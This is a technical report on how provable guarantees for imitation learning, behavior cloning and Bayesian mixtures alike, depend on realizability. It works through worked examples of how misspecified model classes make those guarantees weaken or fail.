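# Realizability and Model Misspecification in Provable Imitation of Humans

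## What imitation guarantees promise and where they assume realizability

In imitation learning, designers record what a person or other expert does in a range of situations, then fit a model that chooses actions in the same way. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs, and the basic training of a language model, which consists of predicting the next piece of a text, is also imitation learning. The method appeals to people who worry about AI safety because, if a system acts as a trusted person would, outcomes that the person would almost never bring about should stay rare. Several groups of researchers have proved versions of this claim. Most of their theorems assume realizability, meaning that the person's true way of choosing actions is one of the candidates that the learner can represent.

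*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a sales representative at a software company who emails potential clients. Suppose a program (the imitator) first watches the representative (the demonstrator), then answers a few of the emails, and eventually answers nearly all of them. Each reply affects what the client writes next, so one odd reply can send the correspondence somewhere the representative would never have taken it. Nobody can restart the relationship with a real client after a mistake.

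### Policies, classes and behavior cloning

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, given the history so far or the current state. When a client asks for a discount, a representative might send the standard refusal with probability 0.9 and pass the request to a manager with probability 0.1. Acting partly at random can be sensible. In a toy example by Cohen and colleagues, a travel agent picks restaurants for clients who want variety, but works by intuition and could not write down the probabilities.

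The policy class is the set of policies the imitator can represent. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, the class contains every policy that some setting of the weights produces. Theorists often assume a finite class to keep the formulas short. Realizability means the demonstrator's policy is in the class, and misspecification means it is not.

The horizon, H, is the number of actions in one episode. A correspondence with 20 replies has a horizon of 20 if each reply counts as one action. If each token (a word fragment that language models produce) counts as an action instead, and each reply runs to 200 tokens, the horizon is 4,000. A policy's trajectory distribution gives the probability of each correspondence that could result if the policy answered every email. A correspondence here includes the clients' messages as well as the replies.

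Behavior cloning is the simplest way to build an imitator. The designers collect n complete correspondences written by the demonstrator and, with no further interaction, choose the policy in the class that fits them best. The usual measure of fit is log loss, the negative logarithm of the policy's probability for the action the demonstrator took. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, 2.30 if it was 0.1, and infinite if it was 0. The best-fitting policy is the one with the lowest total loss over every reply in the record.

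### Three ways to measure the distance

To state how good an imitator is, one needs a distance between two probability distributions P and Q. The literature uses three.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Squared Hellinger distance, written h² below, is the sum over all outcomes x of (√P(x) − √Q(x))². The theorems below use this sum without the factor of 1/2 that some textbooks include. KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of log(P(x)/Q(x)).

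We can compare two imitators of the representative who refuses a discount with probability 0.9 and refers the client upward with probability 0.1. One imitator refers clients too often, with probability 0.2, and the other never refers anyone.

| Distance from the representative | Imitator that refers with probability 0.2 | Imitator that never refers |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
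| Squared Hellinger | 0.020 | 0.103 |
| KL divergence | 0.037 | infinite |

Total variation does not distinguish the two imitators. Hellinger distance is five times larger for the second but still finite. The KL divergence from the representative to the second imitator is infinite, because one time in ten the representative does something to which that imitator gave zero probability. In the other direction, the KL divergence is only 0.105, because the representative gives some probability to everything that the imitator does.

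The same formulas apply to whole correspondences. Over ten independent discount requests, the representative refuses all ten with probability 0.35, and the first imitator does so with probability 0.11. The total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is therefore at least 0.24, compared with 0.10 for a single reply. Because errors can grow with the number of replies, a guarantee about trajectories is stronger than the same guarantee about single replies.

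### From distance to the probability of events

Trajectory distributions matter because everything a company might want to know about the imitator is an event in them, such as the client signing, the client leaving, or someone promising a feature that does not exist. If the trajectory distributions of the demonstrator and the imitator are within 0.05 of each other in total variation, then by definition the probability of any event differs by at most 0.05 between the representative answering the emails and the program answering them.

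The same holds for the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1, such as a client's satisfaction score. The expected reward equals the average, over all thresholds u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the reward exceeds u. Each of these is the probability of an event, so it can shift by at most the total variation distance, and their average cannot shift by more. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, add that whenever the state records the history so far, as an email thread does, the imitator falls short by the full total variation distance on some reward. An imitator that must do well on a reward it never sees therefore has to match the trajectory distribution. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) makes the same point using Hellinger distance, and describes imitation as "essentially equivalent",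 in the worst case, to learning the expert's trajectory distribution.

Total variation is never larger than h, the square root of squared Hellinger distance, so a bound on h² also bounds total variation. If h² is 0.01, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.1 between the representative and the imitator. This is a weak bound for rare events, since an accident with a 1% chance under the representative might have an 11% chance under the imitator. Using Hellinger distance directly gives a somewhat tighter bound. Grouping outcomes into "accident" and "no accident" cannot increase the distance, so the square roots of the two accident probabilities differ by at most h. With h equal to 0.1, an accident that has a 1% chance under the representative has at most a 4% chance under the imitator, and something the representative would never do has at most a 1% chance.

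### The guarantee for behavior cloning

The main modern result on behavior cloning comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Suppose that the class is finite, that it contains the demonstrator's policy, and that the record holds n independent correspondences. Choose an acceptable probability of failure, delta. Then with probability at least 1 − delta, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

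h² ≤ 2 log(class size / delta) / n,

where h² compares the trajectory distributions of the imitator and the demonstrator.

With a million policies in the class and delta at 1%, about 3,700 correspondences bring h² down to 0.01. The horizon does not appear in the formula, which was surprising because in the older analysis of behavior cloning, the number of demonstrations grew with the square of the horizon when every step carried a reward. Researchers had built interactive methods largely to avoid that growth.

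The bound can still depend on the horizon H. If the policy class has a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to H. A language model avoids this because it applies the same weights at every step. The total reward can also grow with H, for instance if every reply earns up to one point, and the bound on the reward then scales with the largest possible total.

The proof uses the ratio of a recorded correspondence's probability under any one policy in the class to its probability under the demonstrator's policy. The clients' behavior contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels. The square root of this ratio, averaged over correspondences that the demonstrator produces, is exactly 1 − h²/2. For n independent correspondences, the product of the square roots therefore averages (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n h²/2). A nonnegative quantity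 rarely exceeds its average by a large factor, so with probability at least 1 − delta the product stays below (class size / delta) × exp(−n h²/2) for every policy in the class at once, including the one that behavior cloning selects.

The proof uses realizability in its last step. Behavior cloning minimizes log loss, so it selects the policy that gives the whole record the highest probability. Under realizability, the demonstrator's policy is in the class, so the selected policy must give the record at least as high a probability as the demonstrator's policy does. The product for the selected policy is therefore at least 1. Since that product is also at most (class size / delta) × exp(−n h²/2), h² cannot exceed the stated bound. If the demonstrator's policy is not in the class, the selected policy may give the record a lower probability than the demonstrator's policy does. The product can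 then fall far below 1, and the inequality no longer forces h² to be small. Rohatgi and colleagues state that the guarantee breaks down in this case.

The guarantee on reward depends on how random the demonstrator is. For a demonstrator who always answers the same thread in the same way, Foster and colleagues proved that the loss in expected reward is at most 4h² times the largest possible total reward, so doubling the data halves the bound. For a demonstrator who varies, the leading term of the bound shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times the data. They also proved that this slower rate is in general unavoidable. It presumably applies to most human demonstrators.

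They also tested the theory by training imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with episodes of varying length. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss in reward did not grow with episode length, and in the game it shrank slightly. Their results on generated text were broadly similar but more mixed. The demonstrator in the robot and game tests was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so those tests provide little evidence about whether a human would fit inside the class.

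### The guarantee for a Bayesian mixture

A Bayesian imitator gives each candidate policy a prior weight, the probability that this candidate is the true policy before any data come in. As it observes the representative's replies, it raises the weight of the candidates that predicted them well and lowers the weight of the others. It predicts the next reply with the weighted average of all the candidates' predictions, called the Bayesian mixture.

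The guarantee for such mixtures goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work, and Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives a compact version. It bounds the sum, over all replies, of the KL divergence from the demonstrator's probabilities to the mixture's at each reply. If the truth has prior weight w, the expected value of this sum over the sequences that the demonstrator produces is at most log(1/w), however long the sequence runs.

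The proof takes three steps.

1. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The expected KL errors of the single steps therefore add up to the KL divergence for the whole sequence, which is the expected value of log(truth's probability of the sequence / mixture's probability of the sequence).
2. The mixture's probability of any sequence is a sum with one term for each candidate, namely its prior weight times the probability it gives to the sequence. No term is negative, and one of them is w times the truth's probability. The mixture's probability is therefore at least w times the truth's.
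3. The ratio in step 1 is then at most 1/w for every possible sequence, and its logarithm is at most log(1/w). So is the expected value.

Step 2 requires realizability. If the demonstrator's policy is not among the candidates, the sum has no term for it. Setting w to zero makes the bound infinite, so it guarantees nothing.

If the true policy starts with a weight of one in a million, the total KL error over all future replies is at most 13.8. The expected number of replies on which the error reaches 0.1 is then at most 138, whether the representative writes a thousand emails or a billion. The theorem does not limit how late these errors can occur. Two candidate policies may agree for years before their predictions differ, and only then can the difference cause errors in the mixture's predictions.

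The two guarantees are more similar than they look. If each policy in a finite class has the same prior weight, log(1/w) is the logarithm of the class size. If n correspondences are then joined into one long sequence, the average error per correspondence is at most log(class size)/n, the same form as the behavior cloning bound.

The mixture bound has several extensions. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) contains a version for infinitely many possible actions, provided they can be listed, as all possible emails can. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that for a class with d continuous parameters, under mild conditions, the total error after n steps grows roughly as (d/2) log n, so the average error per step still goes to zero.

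Exact mixtures over large classes are infeasible to compute in practice, and a trained network can only approximate one. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if the network is within a KL divergence of η from the exact mixture, the total error is at most about 1.6 times the sum of log(1/w) and η/w, where w is the prior weight of the true policy. The second term can be large even when η is small. If w is one in a million, an η of 0.00001 adds about as much as the first term. The bound still requires the true policy to have positive prior weight.

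The mixture bound covers the email program only while it observes the representative writing, because the expected value in the bound runs over sequences that the demonstrator produces. Once the program sends its own replies, the record no longer comes from the representative alone. For this stage, Cohen and colleagues designed a more cautious Bayesian imitator that hands uncertain choices back to the person, but their theorems also assume realizability.

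### Where the research has gone since

Foster and colleagues included a version of their bound for misspecified classes but left a thorough study of the problem to others. Their main result made that study more pressing because, as Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, the apparent advantage of interactive methods over behavior cloning disappears when the learner can represent the expert accurately. The problems that practitioners keep reporting therefore need another explanation, and misspecification is the leading candidate. Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studied it. In 2026, Zhang, Gai and colleagues, in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, and Liu, Wei and Zimmert, in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, studied students that may be unable to represent their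 teacher. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extended its guarantees to misspecified classes because real experts often use richer representations than the learner has. Much of the recent work is aimed at settings where the teacher is a large language model and the student is a smaller one. The teacher's probabilities can then be inspected, unlike those of a human expert such as a sales representative.

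Researchers disagree about how serious the assumption is for human demonstrators. Hutter considered it no serious constraint as long as the class is large enough. The logarithm in both bounds gives this view some support, since going from a million policies to a million million less than doubles the number of correspondences that behavior cloning needs. Cohen and colleagues allowed for a class as broad as all linear-time programs, but still conceded that the assumption is "infeasible" in many contexts because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

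## What it means for a human policy to lie outside the model class

Slightly wrong probabilities in a model of a person may hardly affect a guarantee, but the guarantee can fail if the model treats something the person occasionally does as impossible. Researchers also state the realizability assumption in several versions, some much more demanding than others.

### Exact membership, a grain of truth and absolute continuity

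Foster and colleagues assume that the class contains the expert's policy exactly. If the sales representative refers discount requests to a manager with probability 0.1, and the closest policy in the class does so with probability 0.1001, the assumption is false.

The Bayesian version of the assumption is that the prior puts positive weight on the true policy. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. The term goes back to *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), which studies infinitely repeated games where each player starts with beliefs about the opponents' strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the opponents actually use, players who update by Bayes' rule eventually predict future play accurately.

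Their result builds on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which needs only a weaker condition called absolute continuity. The demonstrator's distribution over infinite sequences is absolutely continuous with respect to the imitator's if every event with probability zero under the imitator's distribution also has probability zero under the demonstrator's. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this condition as two observers agreeing on which events are possible. Blackwell and Dubins proved that, under this condition, the imitator's forecast of the entire future converges in total variation to the demonstrator's true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with probability zero.

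*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses "grain of truth" for a property based on absolute continuity and "strong grain of truth" for one based on positive prior weight. But in this report, "grain of truth" always means positive prior weight.

The proof of the mixture bound requires that the ratio of a sequence's probability under the demonstrator to its probability under the mixture never exceed a fixed limit, 1/w. Absolute continuity allows this ratio to grow without limit. Suppose an imitator considers only one policy, which refers each discount request to the manager with probability 0.1. A newly hired representative refers the m-th request with probability 0.1 + 0.1/m, which is 0.2 for the first request, 0.15 for the second and almost exactly 0.1 after a year. If the first N requests are all referred,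 that sequence is N + 1 times as likely under the representative as under the imitator. For any fixed positive w, N + 1 eventually exceeds 1/w, so there is no grain of truth.

Absolute continuity still holds for this representative. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, explains why, using a theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948. When steps are independent and neither the representative nor the imitator rules out any outcome the other allows, absolute continuity holds exactly when the squared Hellinger distances of the single steps have a finite sum. The sum is finite for a gap of 0.1/m but infinite for a gap of 0.1/√m, even though that gap also shrinks to zero. In the second case, some event has probability 1 under the representative and probability 0 under the imitator.

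Absolute continuity does not limit how slowly the forecasts converge. QuantEcon simulated two observers who start with opposite beliefs about a coin and watch the same tosses. Over 80 sequences, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. A grain of truth, meaning a positive prior weight w on the true distribution, at least limits the total KL error to log(1/w).

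### Learning a value that has zero prior weight

Now suppose the imitator spreads its prior evenly over all referral probabilities from 0 to 1. Each exact value, including the true 0.1, then has prior weight zero, and the bound log(1/w) is infinite. The imitator still learns from the requests it observes. After the representative has referred k of n requests, the imitator estimates the probability that the next request is referred as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. With 100 referrals in 1,000 requests, the estimate is 0.1008.

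This works because values close to 0.1 predict almost as well as 0.1 itself, and together they do have positive weight. The values within a small distance ε of 0.1 have a combined prior weight of 2ε. Predicting with one of them instead of 0.1 adds at most about 5.6ε² of KL error per request. By the same argument as for a single true policy, the total error over n requests is at most about

log(1/(2ε)) + 5.6nε².

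A smaller ε reduces the second term but increases the first. The total is smallest at ε ≈ 0.3/√n, where it is about 4.5 over a thousand requests and 7.9 over a million. It grows as half the logarithm of n, which matches the growth Hutter proved for a single continuous parameter.

Absolute continuity fails in this example because the long-run share of referrals is exactly 0.1 with probability one under the representative, and the imitator gives that event probability zero. As QuantEcon points out, the total variation distance between the two forecasts of the entire future therefore stays at 1 however much data is observed. The imitator gives every finite correspondence positive probability, so the two forecasts differ about what is possible only for infinite sequences. For any fixed number of future replies, they converge. A company can therefore get everything it needs from an imitator that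 satisfies neither a grain of truth nor absolute continuity.

### Three people outside the class

Recent work on misspecification mostly concerns how far the demonstrator is from the class. Rohatgi and colleagues measure this as the smallest h² between the demonstrator's trajectory distribution and that of any policy in the class. Some bounds use a fourth distance, chi-squared, which is the sum over outcomes x of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), where P is the demonstrator's distribution and Q is the policy's. Chi-squared is at least as large as the KL divergence from P to Q, which is at least as large as h².

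In the toy example by Cohen and colleagues, a travel agent serves three clients and decides on four features of each restaurant. The model class allows three probabilities for each client and feature, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which makes 531,441 candidate policies. Cohen and colleagues chose their simulated agent's probabilities from the same three values, so its policy is in the model class. The policy of a real agent who asked for vegetarian options half the time for one client would lie outside it, because 1/2 is not an allowed probability.

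Now suppose a representative telephones the client 1% of the time, but every policy in the class can only write emails. Suppose also that the closest policy matches the representative in every other respect.

The last person is a driver. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* mentions hand gestures at intersections, which people recognize and an autonomous car may not. Suppose a pedestrian waves the driver through half the time, and the driver goes after a wave and waits otherwise. If the car cannot detect the wave, its best imitation of the driver is to go at random half the time.

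| Distance for a single action | Agent between grid points | Representative who telephones | Driver who sees the wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.167 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.586 |
| KL divergence | 0.059 | infinite | 0.693 |
| Chi-squared | 0.125 | infinite | 1.000 |

The travel agent's case is easy to fix with a finer grid. If each feature has a thousand grid values instead of three, some policy is always within 0.0005 of the agent's probability. The logarithm of the class size rises from 13 to 83, so the bound for behavior cloning requires roughly six times as much data.

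The representative who telephones is closer to the class than the travel agent in total variation, but infinitely far from it in KL divergence and chi-squared. A single recorded call gives every policy in the class infinite log loss. If the class allowed calls with probability 0.0001, the KL divergence would be only 0.036, but chi-squared would still be 0.98, about a hundred times the total variation distance. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the bound Foster and colleagues proved for misspecified classes has an error term in chi-squared. The bound therefore gives a useful guarantee for the travel agent when the horizon is short, but none for the representative.

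The driver's distance from the model class depends on whether the trajectory includes the wave, as it does in the table. If the record contains only what the car's sensors pick up, the driver seems to go at random half the time, and a policy that does the same matches the recorded choices perfectly. An engineer could check realizability against those choices and find nothing wrong, but the car would drive off in half the cases where nobody had waved.

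The guarantee fails here because its proof assumes that the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it. In the recorded data, the driver goes only after a wave, so the pedestrian always stays on the curb. Half the times the car goes, the pedestrian has not waved and may step into the road. The car needs a sensor that can detect the wave. More data or a larger model class would not help, because the car's current inputs are the same whether or not the pedestrian waves.

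### From one step to a thousand

The distances in the table are for a single action, while the guarantees apply to whole trajectories. Suppose a demonstrator takes an action that the class rules out with probability 0.001 at each step, independently. The chance of 1,000 steps without one is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. The other 63% of trajectories contain at least one such action, and the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is 0.63. The distance would be 0.02 over 20 replies and 0.98 over 4,000 tokens.

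A gap of 0.001 per step has much less effect if the demonstrator makes some choice with probability 0.5 and the model makes it with probability 0.501. Over 1,000 steps, the total variation distance reaches only about 0.025, and it takes around 800,000 steps to reach 0.63. The demonstrator's randomness hides such a small shift, whereas a single action that the model could never take reveals the difference immediately. The squared Hellinger distance for a single step also differs between the two cases. It is 0.001 for the action that the class rules out and 0.000001 for the shifted choice. These values roughly add across independent steps as long as the total is small.

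How the deviations cluster also matters. Suppose one representative ends every 1,000-token correspondence with a token that the class rules out, while another writes one correspondence in a thousand entirely in such tokens. Both average 0.001 deviations per token, but the first deviates in every correspondence and the second in only 0.1% of them. A developer who knows only the average error per token therefore cannot tell whether the trajectory distributions nearly coincide or barely overlap.

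If the steps are independent and the gap per step between the human and the imitator stays fixed at a nonzero value, however small, Kakutani's theorem implies that the distance between their trajectory distributions tends to 1 as the number of steps grows. A claim that a person is "approximately" in the model class therefore needs a stated time horizon.

### Why real demonstrators fall outside

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* distinguishes misspecification from two other sources of error, imperfect optimization and too few demonstrations. More computing power can reduce optimization error and more demonstrations can reduce sampling error, but neither reduces misspecification if the model class stays fixed.

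One common reason a human policy lies outside the model class is that the model has limited capacity. Rohatgi and colleagues mention models too small to represent the distribution of all text on the internet, and weak students trained on the output of a powerful teacher. Another reason is that an expert may act on everything that has happened so far, while the model sees only the current state. For example, a representative may remember a complaint from last spring, while the program reads only the latest email. In principle, a larger network or a longer input can fix these problems.

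Differences in bodies and senses are harder to remove. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* points out that a humanoid robot cannot exactly reproduce human movements because its body has a different shape. A robot arm without a sense of touch may bring a peg close to a hole but fail to insert it as deftly as a person would. Even when a person records the demonstrations by remotely controlling a robot of the same model, wear and manufacturing flaws can make the learner's robot respond differently. People also change over time, so a policy that fitted someone last year may no longer fit them.

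### Would a class of all computable policies be enough?

One response is to enlarge the class until it contains every policy that a computer program could follow. Cohen and colleagues argue that their theorems barely restrict the class in theory, since it only has to be countable. We can list all programs and give each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. If any program behaves exactly as the person does, the person's policy has positive prior weight. Restricting the list to programs that run in linear time makes their imitator computable, but still far from practical. This restriction may exclude few people, since a person can do only a limited amount of thinking per minute.

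Predicting a person also avoids a problem with modeling the whole world, which would require a system to contain a model of itself. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post announcing the paper by Cohen and colleagues, dismisses this worry for imitation because "the imitator can just be bigger than the demonstrator". That reply fails if the person is also predicting the imitator, since each would then have to be bigger than the other. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that contains all computable ones along with the best responses to them. However, their strategies are only limit-computable, so a program can approximate them ever more closely, but there may be no way to tell how close it has come.

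Most policies are not computable at all, which is one objection to the proposal. Wyeth and colleagues observe that a strategy without randomness can amount to an endless string of zeros and ones, which encodes a real number, and that almost all real numbers are uncomputable. A person's probability of referring a client could likewise be a number that no program can produce. This matters little in practice, because the class includes a short program that applies Laplace's rule and so learns any fixed referral probability, computable or not. The only drawback is that the total error no longer stays below a fixed limit.

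The size of the prior weight is a much bigger problem. In the discussion below the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human has a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. A weight of that size corresponds to a program of about 12 terabytes. The logarithm in the mixture bound is then about 7 × 10¹³, so the bound allows an error of 0.1 on up to 7 × 10¹⁴ replies. At a thousand emails a day, those replies would take about two billion years. The bounds for the cautious imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues are worse, because they grow with roughly the fourth power of 1/w.

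Cohen and colleagues replied, informally, that the true policy's weight should rise quickly at first. If half of the candidates confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the true policy's weight. In the discussion below the post, a defender of the approach added that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would fail to predict even one given paragraph. Even if each email multiplied the true policy's weight by 2 to the power of 1,000, the imitator would still need a hundred billion emails to make up for the low prior Christiano guessed. Christiano accepted that progress would be fast for a while, but replied that someone would then have to prove this step too, since the system's safety would depend on it. He also suspected that a usable result would have to give up realizability.

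Exact mixtures of that size are infeasible, so developers train systems with a fixed architecture. The model class of such a system is far smaller than the one in the theorem, so it is less plausible that the class contains the human policy exactly.

Computability also doesn't help with information that the imitator never receives. A program that reproduced the representative exactly would need the same inputs, including how the representative slept and what colleagues said at lunch. If these influences follow some computable pattern, the class contains a policy that averages over them, and the theorem's assumption may hold for the recorded replies. But if the representative promises a feature only after hearing from the engineers that it is finished, an imitator without that information would learn to make the promise just as often and could make it when the feature is unfinished.

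## Compounding error when a cloned policy cannot represent the human

An imitator that rarely errs on the demonstrator's own data can still do badly when it acts alone, because each error changes the situations it meets next. The classic explanation of this compounding error problem, from 2010, does not involve misspecification. Its upper bound on the resulting loss is correct, but more recent results show that the bound is often far too loose for a realizable class, and that misspecification can make the loss grow with the horizon again.

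### The argument of 2010

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) relates an imitator's error rate on the demonstrator's states to its performance when it chooses every action itself. Suppose the sales representative always answers a given thread the same way, and each reply earns up to one point. Let e be the probability that the imitator would reply differently from the representative, averaged over the H replies in correspondences that the representative handles.

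1. The H error probabilities add up to He, so the chance that the imitator departs from the representative at least once is at most He.
2. Until the first departure both have written the same replies, so the error rates measured on the representative's threads still apply.
3. After the first departure those rates no longer apply. In the worst case the imitator loses every remaining point, which is at most H.

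The expected loss is therefore at most He × H, or H²e.

Whether the loss grows this fast depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the client leaves for good after one odd reply, and the imitator sends an odd reply with probability 0.001 each time. The imitator loses 0.21 points on average over 20 replies and 18.8 over 200, so a correspondence ten times as long leads to a loss about ninety times as large. If the client ignored each odd reply and carried on, the losses would be only 0.02 and 0.2 points.

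Nobody could win that client back, but in other cases the demonstrator could recover and the imitator has never seen how. A careful driver seldom puts a wheel on the gravel, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back onto the road, and we can't infer what the car will do on the gravel from a low error rate on the driver's own states. According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell showed that a loss of order H²e can occur in a problem with only three states. Interactive methods such as DAgger therefore have the demonstrator also label the situations that the imitator gets into.

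### Why the growth disappears under realizability

The bound takes e as given. To know how the loss depends on the horizon, we also need to know how small e becomes after a given number of demonstrations.

Suppose again that the representative never varies, and that a finite class of policies, which also never vary, includes the representative's. If a candidate departs from the representative in a fraction p of correspondences, the chance that none of n recorded correspondences shows a difference is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). With probability at least 1 − delta, every candidate that fits the whole record therefore has p no larger than log(class size / delta)/n. With a million candidates, delta at 1% and 3,700 correspondences, p is at most 0.5%. Even if the imitator loses every point in the correspondences where it departs from the representative, the expected loss is at most 0.1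 points for 20 replies and 1 point for 200, so the bound grows with H rather than H².

The older analysis uses the same record to bound e. A candidate that goes wrong in 0.5% of correspondences might go wrong on every reply in them, so e could be as high as 0.5%. The 2010 argument multiplies this by H to get the chance of a departure, as if the errors were spread out at one per correspondence. For 200 replies this gives a bound of about 200 points, which is the most the imitator could earn. But the same errors cannot be both bunched and spread out, so one factor of H is an artifact of the analysis.

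Foster and colleagues proved the general version for log loss, which also covers candidates that randomize. Their proof uses the probability that the imitator and demonstrator disagree at least once in a trajectory. This probability is the same whichever of the two we follow, because they act identically until they first disagree. If the demonstrator does not randomize, the probability is at most 4h², and the bound on h² does not depend on H.

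Longer episodes can still require more data, because the total reward is larger. Foster and colleagues proved that when the demonstrator randomizes and each reply can earn a point, keeping the loss below a fixed number of points can require a number of demonstrations proportional to the square of the episode length, H², even with only two candidate policies.

All these results require the demonstrator's policy to be in the policy class. If it is not, every candidate policy may conflict with the demonstrations somewhere, and behavior cloning has to accept one kind of error to reduce another. The policy that minimizes log loss can then be a poor match for the demonstrator's trajectory distribution.

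### The approximation ratio

Let m stand for the misspecification, the smallest h² that any policy in the class achieves. No method that selects a policy from the class can get below m. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore ask for guarantees of the form

h² ≤ (approximation ratio) × m + (a term that goes to zero as n grows),

where h² is the distance for the policy that the method selects. A ratio of 1 would mean that, with unlimited data, the method does as well as the best policy in the class. A ratio of 100 makes the bound on lost reward 100 times larger for a demonstrator who never varies. For one who varies, it makes the main part of the bound, which is proportional to h, 10 times larger.

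Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a class of just two policies for which log loss selects the wrong one no matter how much data is available. Their abstract construction can be translated into the sales example. Suppose each correspondence has 100 replies and the representative answers in whatever language the client uses. One client in 10,000 writes in Dutch. Another 2.3% have Dutch names but write in English, and the rest are ordinary English-speaking clients.

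- Policy A answers everyone who writes in English correctly. With clients who write in Dutch, it uses Dutch for each reply with probability only 0.1.
- Policy B answers the Dutch writers correctly. With clients who have Dutch names but write in English, it sends the first reply in Dutch with probability 0.2, then continues in English.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from the representative | 0.0001 | 0.0046 |
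| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.0049 |
| Average log loss per correspondence | 0.023 | 0.005 |

Policy A is much closer to the representative. It goes wrong in one correspondence in 10,000, while policy B goes wrong in about one in 220. But policy B's log loss is less than a quarter of policy A's, so behavior cloning selects policy B, and a longer record makes this choice more certain. The approximation ratio in this example is 24.

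The two measures disagree because log loss adds up over replies. A single Dutch correspondence adds 2.30 to policy A's log loss for each of its 100 replies, or 230 in total. The trajectory almost certainly diverges from the representative's within the first reply or two, so the remaining 98 or so make little difference to the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 2 for any correspondence. As correspondences get longer, log loss exaggerates policy A's rare failure more, and policy B's failure can be more common without changing the choice. With 1,000 replies, 23% of clients could have Dutch names, and the ratio would be 243.

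### How bad the ratio can get

The general result requires a limit on how strongly the policies in the class can underrate the demonstrator's actions. Let W be the largest ratio, over all policies, situations and actions, between the probability that the demonstrator gives to an action and the probability that the policy gives to it. In the Dutch example W is 10, because the representative always answers Dutch writers in Dutch and policy A does so with probability 0.1. Rohatgi and colleagues call this a density ratio bound. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − delta, behavior cloning with log loss satisfies, up to a constant factor,

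h² ≤ log(class size / delta)/n + log W × log(1/delta)/n + (H log W / delta) × m.

The approximation ratio is therefore of order H log W / delta.

The proof starts from the fact that the selected policy has no more log loss on the record than the best policy in the class, so it is enough to bound how far the best policy's log loss exceeds the demonstrator's. The expected excess at each step is at most about log W times the squared Hellinger distance for that step. This distance cannot be much larger than the distance for the whole trajectory, so the H steps together contribute at most about H log W × m. The factor 1/delta accounts for the chance that the record contains unusually many trajectories that the best policy fits badly.

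This improves greatly on the earlier bound for misspecified classes, which uses the chi-squared distance. For policy A that distance is about 10⁹⁶, because policy A answers a Dutch writer in Dutch 100 times in a row with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In general, converting chi-squared into Hellinger distance would introduce a factor of W to the power of H, whereas the new bound has H log W, which is 230 here. The new bound can still guarantee nothing, however. With delta at 1%, the ratio becomes 23,000, and multiplying it by policy A's 0.0002 gives 4.6, which is more than the largest possible value of h².

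Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that behavior cloning's error does depend on delta. For any H and W, and any delta below one half, they constructed a problem with two policies and H log W recorded trajectories. The best policy has a squared distance of order delta/(H log W), but with probability at least delta, behavior cloning returns a policy whose squared distance is of order 1.

A variant of the Dutch example shows how this can happen. Suppose the record holds 230 correspondences, one client in 4,600 writes in Dutch, and policy B now opens in Dutch a fifth of the time with every client who writes in English. About 95% of such records contain no Dutch correspondence, so behavior cloning selects policy A. In the other 5% or so, a single Dutch correspondence is enough to make policy A's log loss at least 230, while policy B's is about 51. Behavior cloning then selects policy B, which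 starts about a fifth of future correspondences in the wrong language.

Any guarantee for log loss must allow for this, either with a factor of 1/delta in the ratio or with a larger data term. Rohatgi and colleagues give a second bound without 1/delta in the ratio, but its data term includes H log W × log(1/delta)/n. Enough data makes the dependence on delta negligible, but no amount of data removes the factor H log W from the ratio, as the first Dutch example shows.

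### When one excluded action decides everything

If a policy in the class gives probability zero to something the demonstrator does, W is infinite and there may be no finite ratio. Suppose policy A never writes in Dutch. One Dutch correspondence in the record then gives it infinite log loss, and behavior cloning selects policy B, even if policy B opens half of all English correspondences in Dutch. Even if only one client in a million writes in Dutch, a record long enough to contain one of them would rule out policy A. The best policy can therefore be arbitrarily close to the representative while the selected policy stays far away.

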